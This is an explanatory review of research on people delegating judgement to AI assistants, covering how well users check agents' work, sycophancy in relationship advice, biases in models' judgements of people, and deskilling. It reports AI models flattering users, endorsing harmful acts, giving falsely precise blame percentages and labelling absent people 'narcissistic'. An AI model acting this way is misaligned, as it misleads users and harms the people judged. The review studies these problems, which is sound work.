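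The researchers then tested three summaries of finished tasks on 12 people: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text justifying the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of which user requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps, such as visiting the aquarium's website and calculating the saving, without showing that the agent guessed a price.

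For the final experiment, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant evidence. Another 12 people each judged four results with the standard log and four with the new display. Half the results were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Standard log | New display |
|---|---|---|
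| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved people about 40 seconds when they caught an error, but it didn't help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer correct results, which could easily be chance. People who missed an error became more confident that the result was right. With so few people, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but it would matter because confident users have less reason to check the result again.

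Part of the problem may be that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers made it by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. People could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

### Mistakes that pass the first check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when nothing looks wrong. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. Two of the six programs were correct, two had a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a "silent" mistake that the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

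Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes with usable results. Checking harder wasn't enough, because many people checked the wrong thing.

| What participants did | Silent mistakes, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
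| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should be zero, not the full charge. Running the supplied example again, testing a cancelled charge or telling the agent to "check the code" might not reveal it. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the mistake but didn't realise what the result meant.

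People rated their confidence on 43 of the silent mistakes they failed to fix, and for 34 of these (79%) they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of silent mistakes, compared with 17% for beginners, although each group had only six or seven people. The beginners' lower rate is a concern for personal assistants, because people often delegate tasks they couldn't do well themselves.

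Participants saw their results after three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent mistakes before this feedback and 51% after it. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but were better at recognising mistakes after the feedback. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Seeing an obvious failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the difference is weak evidence at most. If it holds up, a traveller who notices a mistake by her assistant may go back to skimming its work after one correct booking.

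The tasks were small, and some of the planted mistakes were much harder to catch than others. Participants fixed the mistake in 75% of cases in the refund task but in only 8% in the hardest task. The overall rate of 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people would miss an assistant's mistakes in everyday use.

### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

An explanation is most likely to help when using it to check the answer takes less effort than redoing the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that verifying an agent's work can take longer than doing the work by hand. In that case, accepting the answer unchecked may be sensible if a mistake would do little harm.

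Like a question or a disclosure, a check should save more on average than it costs. If *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *s* the share of mistakes that a check would catch, and *v* its cost, checking is worthwhile when

*sqL* > *v*

An explanation can help by reducing *v* or raising *s*. If it does neither, it may make the user more confident without helping her find mistakes.

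Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that the Pinecrest's reception is open all night, and there is a 2% chance that this is wrong. If it is, finding another room at midnight would cost her $150 extra, so a check that always caught the mistake would save her $3 on average. If looking up the opening hours herself takes $5 worth of time, she should skip it. If the assistant links to the line on the hotel's website that gives the hours, checking might take 30 cents' worth of time, so she should do it.

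Suppose the assistant says that the Pinecrest is the cheapest well-rated hotel within a mile, and explains that it compared 60 hotels by price, rating and distance. There is a 20% chance that it missed one that costs $60 less, so a perfect check would save $12 on average. But to find a hotel the assistant missed, the user would have to repeat the search, which might take $30 worth of time. The explanation doesn't make the search quicker, because it doesn't include the hotels the assistant overlooked. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment had the same difficulty. They could check individual facts, but when asked whether the search was complete, they said, "I can't really check that."

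The assistant could make this claim easier to check by linking to a booking site with her dates and filters already set and the results sorted by price. She would see in half a minute whether that site had anything cheaper. The check would miss hotels that aren't on the site, but even if it caught only half the mistakes, it would help her more than a perfect check she won't do.

The assistant could also raise *s* by pointing the traveller to the part most likely to be wrong. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 26 of the 40 silent mistakes where they had checked a risk related to the requirements, but only 2 of the other 31. If the assistant says "I couldn't confirm that reception is open at 11:30 pm, so call this number" instead of "Please check the details", the traveller doesn't have to guess which details matter.

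An explanation does little to help the user check the assistant's interpretation of her colleague's email, because only he can confirm what he meant. If the assistant says he is annoyed because "Noted" is a curt reply to a long proposal, it cites a word she has already read.

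## How reliable are assistants' judgements about people?

The Denver traveller could ask her colleague what "Noted" meant, but many people take such questions to an AI, including whether a partner's text was sarcastic or who was at fault in an argument. They could also have an assistant rank job applicants, shortlist dating matches or decide which callers to put through.

### What people hand over

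In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 young adults in romantic relationships about using AI after a conflict. Of those who used it, 64.4% did so for emotional relief, 59.3% to analyse what had happened, and 55.9% to infer the other person's thoughts or actions. On average, they rated their trust in what AI wrote about relationships at 5.5 out of 7.

The survey is too small to show how common this is. The published percentages fit a group of 59 users, so 55.9% would be 33 people. Their average age was about 22, and the survey doesn't show how often they asked or whether they acted on the answers.

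Larger samples suggest that asking for relationship advice is a small part of what people do with AI, but that many people have tried it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those, or roughly 4,500 conversations, were about relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey, *Singles in America*, in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The survey's name suggests that this figure may cover only single people.

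There is less evidence about the other tasks. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) notes that organisations already use AI to screen job candidates and assess credit, but gives no figures. It also isn't clear how many people use a personal assistant to judge others, such as when choosing a lodger.

Some users ask an assistant for help talking to someone rather than for a judgement about that person. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young Americans. One had described to an AI how his important talks with a particular person usually went, then asked for wording that wouldn't set the person off and a way to end the conversation if he had to. Such advice still relies on a prediction about someone absent, but the user soon finds out whether the prediction was right.

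### Why confidence is hard to earn

An assistant can't look up a motive, so it has to infer one from behaviour, and the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. Suppose the colleague is annoyed by 20% of the proposals he receives, and that when he is annoyed he sends a curt reply 60% of the time. If he is also curt 30% of the time when he isn't annoyed, the chance that a curt reply means annoyance is

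0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

If he is curt only 5% of the time when he isn't annoyed, the chance that he is annoyed is 75%. The email is the same in both cases, but the chance changes with how he usually writes, which the traveller may know and the assistant often doesn't.

Assistants and their users also get little feedback on these judgements, and the feedback they do get is selective. Suppose an assistant screens 100 people, 30 of whom are suitable, and passes 20 on to the user.

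| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Rejected | 15 | 65 | 80 |

The user meets the 20 people in the top row, finds that 15 are suitable, and concludes that the assistant is right 75% of the time. She never learns that it rejected 15 of the 30 suitable people.

She would see the same 75% with a much better or a much worse assistant. If only 16 of the 100 people had been suitable, the assistant would have found all but one. If 60 had been suitable, it would have missed 45, and picking 20 people at random would have given her 12 suitable ones on average, only three fewer than the assistant found.

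Learning from the user's complaints could make the assistant worse. She can complain about the five unsuitable people she met but not about the suitable people she never met, so the assistant learns to be stricter. If it puts forward only 10 people next time and 9 are suitable, its apparent success rate rises to 90%, but it misses 21 suitable people instead of 15.

The user could check by looking at a random sample of the rejected people. If she looked at 8 of the 80, she would find 1.5 suitable ones on average, with about a 17% chance of finding none. This is easy for phone calls, since she can listen to the voicemails, but for a job it would take eight extra interviews.

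An assistant's judgement about someone can also seem correct because the user acted on it. If the assistant describes her colleague's "Noted" as hostile and the traveller replies coldly, the colleague may become hostile. The traveller would then think the assistant had been right all along.

### How models weigh a stranger's character

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 people. Each model or person read a description of someone, then rated a manager, set the size of a loan or donation, or chose how many days to travel with a guide or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, integrity (holding to good principles) and benevolence (caring about others' interests), as well as age, gender and religion. The models made 43,200 simulated decisions.

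Models and people both generally favoured those who seemed competent and honest, but the models followed the descriptions much more closely. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with loan size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Competence | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
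| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| People | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The models differed most in how benevolence affected their lending. It clearly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's loans but barely affected o3-mini's. Once the other two traits were taken into account, most models lent slightly less to kinder applicants. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which assistant the lender used.

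People showed a strong *halo effect*, meaning they also saw a competent person as kinder and more honest. The models' judgements of the three traits were more separate, which could be an advantage because a competent person may still be dishonest.

The models' demographic biases were strongest when money was involved. Most recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. Most also recommended lending more to Jewish applicants than to Christian ones, by roughly $2,000 to $14,000 depending on the model. The models showed little demographic bias in the babysitter scenario.

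Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent biases in people than in the models, but their study was less able to detect biases in people. It had about 200 people per scenario, compared with roughly 1,700 decisions per scenario from each model. Asking one model repeatedly will also produce more uniform answers than asking 200 different people. The loans were hypothetical, so the study can't show whether the models or the people would have picked the borrowers who repaid.

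Assistants can also be biased against men when they assign blame. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator admits to bad behaviour, such as controlling a partner's money, and varied only the narrator's gender. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on men an average of 23 percentage points more often than on women. The gap was 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 and 37.4 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

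Changing the narrator's gender in these stories also changed the partner's, so the models may have been responding partly to a greater danger when a man coerces a woman. In conflicts outside relationships, where the other person's gender wasn't stated, the gap was only about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro also did the scoring, and it could have its own bias. Even so, a single adjustment for gender can't correct an assistant that favours men as borrowers and women as partners.

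### One side of the story

When someone asks an assistant about an argument with their partner, it usually gets only that person's account, which can mislead it even if it reasons perfectly from what it is told. Suppose six facts matter, three in favour of each partner, and each fact doubles the odds that the partner it favours was right. With all six facts, the odds are even. If the user mentions all three of hers but only one of her partner's, the odds are 4 to 1 in her favour, so the assistant would be 80% sure that she was right. To do better, it would have to ask what she left out, or allow for the chance that she left something out.

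How a user tells a story can also change an assistant's judgement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. They then changed how the stories were told but kept the events the same. Trivial changes, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models were simply asked again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%.

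Some of that effect may come from the instructions, which also changed to fit each format. In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed where the instructions appeared, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, and the verdicts agreed only about two thirds of the time. Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more than changing the story did. Verdicts were least stable for conflicts in which nobody was to blame, which probably include many everyday misunderstandings.

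Users who insist they are right don't reliably get a more favourable verdict from the models. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often led the models to assign the narrator more blame. But a calm, neutral account may get a different verdict from an angry account of the same events.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model on 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each person's side. In 24.6% of them, the model cleared both narrators of blame. This rose to 62.7% when the researchers gave the model a strongly sycophantic persona. (*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.) One woman interviewed for *ASIDE* seems to have experienced this problem. She said her partner's AI, having heard only his side, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict."

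In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all conversations that asked for guidance. It often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users pushed back more often on relationships than on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%).

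### Siding with the user

Cheng and colleagues' March 2026 paper in *Science* is the most thorough study of how this affects people. It first compares 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. According to its abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

On 3,027 questions asking for advice, AI models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time and people endorsed it 39% of the time, a gap of about 48 percentage points. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for Mistral-7B to 55 points for Llama-17B.

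These rates count only the answers that clearly took a side. Models usually approved in those answers, but the typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers.

The models also endorsed the poster's action in 51% of 2,000 AmItheAsshole posts where readers had judged the poster to be wrong. They endorsed the action in 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

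Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who got an endorsing AI and people who got a critical one.

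| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to be from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

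"Repair" meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the endorsing one. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. But people who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. That is a problem because participants rated the endorsing and critical AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). The endorsing AIs seldom told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language, so even someone looking for flattery could easily miss it.

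Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticized the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, arguing that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is perfect and that their results held when they used paid online workers instead. They agreed that friends might answer differently from strangers. A user who would otherwise have asked her best friend may therefore lose little by asking a sycophantic AI.

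The experiments didn't include a neutral AI, so they can't show how much of the effect came from endorsement making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

A later study with some of the same researchers did include a neutral AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people take part in a test of how they viewed the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the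 right. But it suggests that replacing a sycophantic assistant with a merely neutral one would change less than the table implies. (The same paper also followed people for three weeks, which bears on the long-term effects of delegation.)

It's also hard to say how much harm the lost apologies did. Reddit readers had agreed that an apology was due in the imagined conflicts, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

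### Verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The study, from Anthropic, used Claude itself to rate conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values.

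Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Possible false beliefs were most often about other people's mental states. The usual cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. The next most common cause was *false precision*, giving an exact answer to a question that has none. In some conversations, Claude estimated the probability that a romantic approach would work and told the user to wait "3-4 hours" before replying. In others, it divided the blame for a conflict into percentages.

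A figure such as "70% his fault" can't be checked for calibration, and neither can a guess about the colleague's mood. The figure also makes a one-sided account look like a measurement.

Claude also confidently labelled people "toxic", "abusive" or "narcissistic" when it knew them only from the user's description. "Narcissistic" can suggest a personality disorder, which a clinician would diagnose by examining the person. A warning about abuse may still be right and urgent. If a user says that her partner hits her, the assistant should help her get safe without waiting to hear his side. To do that, it can respond to what she says he did without diagnosing him.

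Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted against their own values, often with regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

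User approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a judgement about someone was sound, and training on it could make these judgements worse. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people don't dislike every form of sycophancy, and that it overlaps with empathy, so making assistants colder isn't an obvious solution.

These problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the reasons are unclear. Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to share personal troubles. The problems also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, whereas a new model is released all at once.

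The 8% figure is also uncertain. In tests, Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Claude could rate a conversation moderate when a human would rate it mild and still be within one level, yet the 8% depends on the distinction between mild and moderate. The ratings also describe what could happen, and seldom show what the user did next.

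Newer models may do better. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The tests deliberately used conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so they show an improvement under difficult conditions but don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### The case for an outside view

Without an assistant's judgement, users would usually rely on their own, which is also flawed. Like the assistant, a person in the middle of an argument knows only one side, and they have more reason to favour it. Zhang and colleagues cite research covering 25 experiments in which trying to imagine someone else's perspective did not make people more accurate about it.

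An AI can also ignore irrelevant factors that sway people. *Judge AI* (2026) gave language models a legal case that researchers had earlier given to federal judges. The models mostly decided as the judges had, but legally irrelevant sympathy for one of the parties influenced only the judges. A user choosing between two lodgers might benefit from an assistant that isn't swayed by charm. However, unlike a court, an assistant giving relationship advice doesn't hear both sides or have written rules to follow.

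Even the sycophantic models in Cheng and colleagues' study did not endorse the user in about half of the AmItheAsshole posts. Some of those users may have got a more honest answer than their friends would have given. One young person interviewed for *ASIDE* found AI feedback "very fair" and felt less sad after getting it. Another said it cleared up unnecessary misunderstandings.

In the 25 experiments, asking the other person improved accuracy, and an assistant can make that easier. *ASIDE*, a system for couples, replays an argument they had by text as a cartoon, with the AI's guesses about what each person was thinking. The partners correct the guesses separately, then look at the result together. A wrong guess need not do much harm, because the person it describes can correct it. Only ten couples have tried the system, so it's too early to say whether it helps relationships.

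### What a well-hedged answer would say

Suppose the Denver traveller asks, "Is he annoyed with me?" A good answer might be:

"I can't tell from this email. He may be annoyed or busy, or he may have doubts about the proposal that he'd rather raise in person. Does he usually write replies this short? You could answer now with 'Thanks. I'm back on Wednesday. Is there anything you'd like me to look at before then?'"

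The assistant doesn't give a percentage because it doesn't know how he usually writes. It asks about his writing habits instead, since they could move the chance that he is annoyed from 33% to 75%. The reply it suggests works whether he is annoyed, busy or unconvinced, so she can send it without knowing which.

The assistant also mentions that the proposal may have problems, which the user may not want to hear. This matters because people often take a neutral answer as agreement. If she insists that he is always hostile, the assistant should ask what he has done before and change its answer only if she gives new evidence.

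If a user asks who was at fault in an argument, the assistant can judge the behaviour she describes and make clear what that judgement is based on: "If he promised to call and didn't, it makes sense that you're upset. I've only heard your side, though. What would he say happened?"

When an assistant shortlists applicants, it should also show the user some of those it rejected. For example, it could say, "I ranked these five highest because of their experience. The applications don't show how reliable anyone is. Here are two who narrowly missed out and two picked at random from the rest, in case I've overlooked someone good."

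## What does long-term delegation do to users' own judgement and relationships?

Suppose the Denver traveller asks her assistant about every curt email for a year. She might get worse at reading her colleagues without help, which researchers call *deskilling*. She might keep the skill but lose the habit of using it, and ask the assistant before forming her own view. Or she might come to prefer the assistant's advice or company to that of her friends. Any of these could happen without the others, though people often treat them as one worry.

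To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the assistant. They could collect emails whose writers had recorded what they meant, randomly give half of a group of volunteers an assistant for six months, and then ask everyone to interpret new emails unaided. If scores typically varied by 10 percentage points from person to person, 100 people per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 4 points. To show a loss of habit, researchers would have to observe people while the assistant is available and measure, for example, how often they reply without consulting it. Someone who had lost only the habit would still do well on the unaided test. To show a change in preference, researchers could look at whether people turn to the assistant or to another person when they could ask either, and at how they feel about the people in their lives.

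The best evidence so far is on how long-term delegation affects users' preferences. There is much less on how it affects their judgement and relationships. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) write that there is almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

### Three weeks of sympathetic advice

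Ibrahim and colleagues, whose test of blame after a single conversation is described in the previous section, also ran five studies with 3,075 people in early 2026. They preregistered the studies, meaning that they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. All the conversations used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any leftover praise.

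The first three studies looked at what people want from an adviser and what a single conversation changes. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close. They valued understanding and validation much more from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the AIs. They rated the sycophantic AI higher on understanding and validation, which the first group had valued more from people, but no higher on practical advice. In the third, 592 people talked to one of the AIs and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough.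 Both effects were small.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups on 7-point scales.

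| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points smaller |
| How much better understood they felt by people than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No reliable difference |
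| Intellectual humility | No reliable difference |

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This preference shifted early and then stayed about the same, so the results don't show people gradually turning away from their friends. But people did feel increasingly understood by the AI, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants with memory could have stronger effects.

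The difference in social satisfaction was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference was statistically associated with the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI. This fits the researchers' explanation that an endlessly understanding AI makes friends seem worse by comparison. But the same people rated both their social satisfaction and how understood they felt, so someone who'd had a bad week with friends might have rated both lower.

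The comparison also doesn't show whether either AI was better or worse for people than no AI, because the satisfaction figures came from weekly surveys and the group without AI took only the first and last surveys. In principle, the difference in satisfaction could have arisen because the neutral AI raised it rather than because the sycophantic one lowered it.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who picked another AI to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Compared with those who chose the challenging AI, they also found their choice easier to talk to. People who chose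 the challenging AI were more likely to cite objective advice. Users may know which assistant is more objective and still prefer the other.

A three-week study can't show whether these effects would grow, level off or fade over years, or whether people who are slightly less satisfied with their friends eventually see less of them. The researchers also paid participants to have four conversations a week on set themes, which differs from turning to an assistant when something goes wrong. And they never tested how well participants could work out what another person thought, so the study can't show whether they got worse at it.

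### What recruiters say they have lost and gained

Many recruiters now use AI to judge people. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about using generative AI to write job descriptions, screen applicants and summarise interviews.

Several people who used AI in hiring had stopped doing parts of the work by hand. One said of CVs, "I'm not going to read that. It's like you're reading a book." Another kept full transcripts of his interviews but said people very rarely went back to them, because the AI's summaries went to the hiring manager. A third said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants her AI agent approved, but she still felt in control because she was the one responsible.

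These are mostly changes of habit, and the recruiters might still be able to read a CV well if they had to. The stronger worry was about junior staff, who may never learn the skill. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to become more independent because she didn't want to reach the point where "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Another, who used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, said, "I'm just reading from a prompter," though she knew that training would teach her more.

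A director of recruitment said his team used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong there, and it affected the ranking of candidates before anyone asked why it was included. A recruiter has to know what the job needs to notice such an item, and someone who always starts from the AI's list may not learn that.

Recruiters also gained skills. One learned spreadsheet formulas by having ChatGPT write them and explain why they failed, and can now write one type of formula without help. The recruiter who read out AI-written questions also had AI explain technical job descriptions in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates. Both skills are useful, but they are different from the ability to judge applicants.

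In one respect, AI made recruiters rely more on their own judgement of people. Applicants now use it to polish their CVs, so a perfect match looks suspicious, and several recruiters had turned to "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit a team. This gives them more practice at judging people in person, but practice doesn't improve their judgement if nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Surati and colleagues also warn that relying on such impressions invites bias, and one recruiter admitted that her own bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring".

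The interviews covered what recruiters noticed about themselves and didn't measure whether they got worse at choosing people. A recruiter who had lost a skill without noticing couldn't have reported it. The sample was also narrow. Of the 560 people first contacted, 19 took part, and all 19 used generative AI.

### Evidence from mathematics, medicine and programming

Researchers can measure the effects of delegation when answers are easy to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with *offloading*, in which people hand over a defined step, such as a sum, but keep control of the reasoning.

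Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, but they weren't told that it gave the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. The table shows how many puzzles people got right, including those on which they didn't consult the chatbot.

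| Experiment | No AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, paid and told the result each time | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People with access to it were also more confident overall than those without (77% against 65%), even though it was often wrong.

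"Surrender" is a harsh word for some of this. As in the experiments with film questions, participants didn't know how often the advice would be wrong. Even with this chatbot, they did slightly better than people without AI, since the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%. But the experiments do show that many people stopped checking within minutes, on puzzles that nearly half of those without AI got right.

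Paying people and telling them the result raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. But it also raised accuracy by 22 points among people without AI, compared with 15 points among people given wrong advice. The accuracy gap between people with a right chatbot and people with a wrong one hardly changed, at about 36 points instead of 38. People seem to have thought harder in general, but their accuracy still depended almost as much on whether the AI was right.

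Each person did only seven puzzles in one sitting, so the experiments concern what people do while help is available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looks at skill over years. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked some of them to two in-person contests that ban AI. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relied on signs that AI use would probably leave in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer rapid corrections.

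Among users who hadn't reached the contests, a trace of AI use one standard deviation stronger went with a gain of about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had reached them. Recent entrants who reached the college contest did somewhat better in its AI-free finals if their practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern, though this result is borderline (*p* = 0.055). Yao interprets the results to mean that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select for the second group. People weren't assigned to use AI, so the groups may also have differed in talent or motivation from the start.

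Yao also cites more direct measurements. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors working without the AI found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. In an experiment with secondary school students, ordinary ChatGPT raised marks during maths practice by 48% but lowered them by 17% in an exam without AI. In a study by Dell'Acqua, where the task was closer to judging people, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

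These results make a loss of social skill plausible, but reading people differs from maths or medicine in ways that could make delegation either less or more harmful. A doctor who always has AI beside her may get no unaided practice, but the traveller still reads faces and voices at every meeting, which should protect her skill. However, she seldom learns what "Noted" meant, whereas a maths student eventually learns the right answer. If years of practice without feedback teach people little, they have less skill to lose, and an assistant's misreading is also less likely to be noticed.

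### Whether judging people well takes practice

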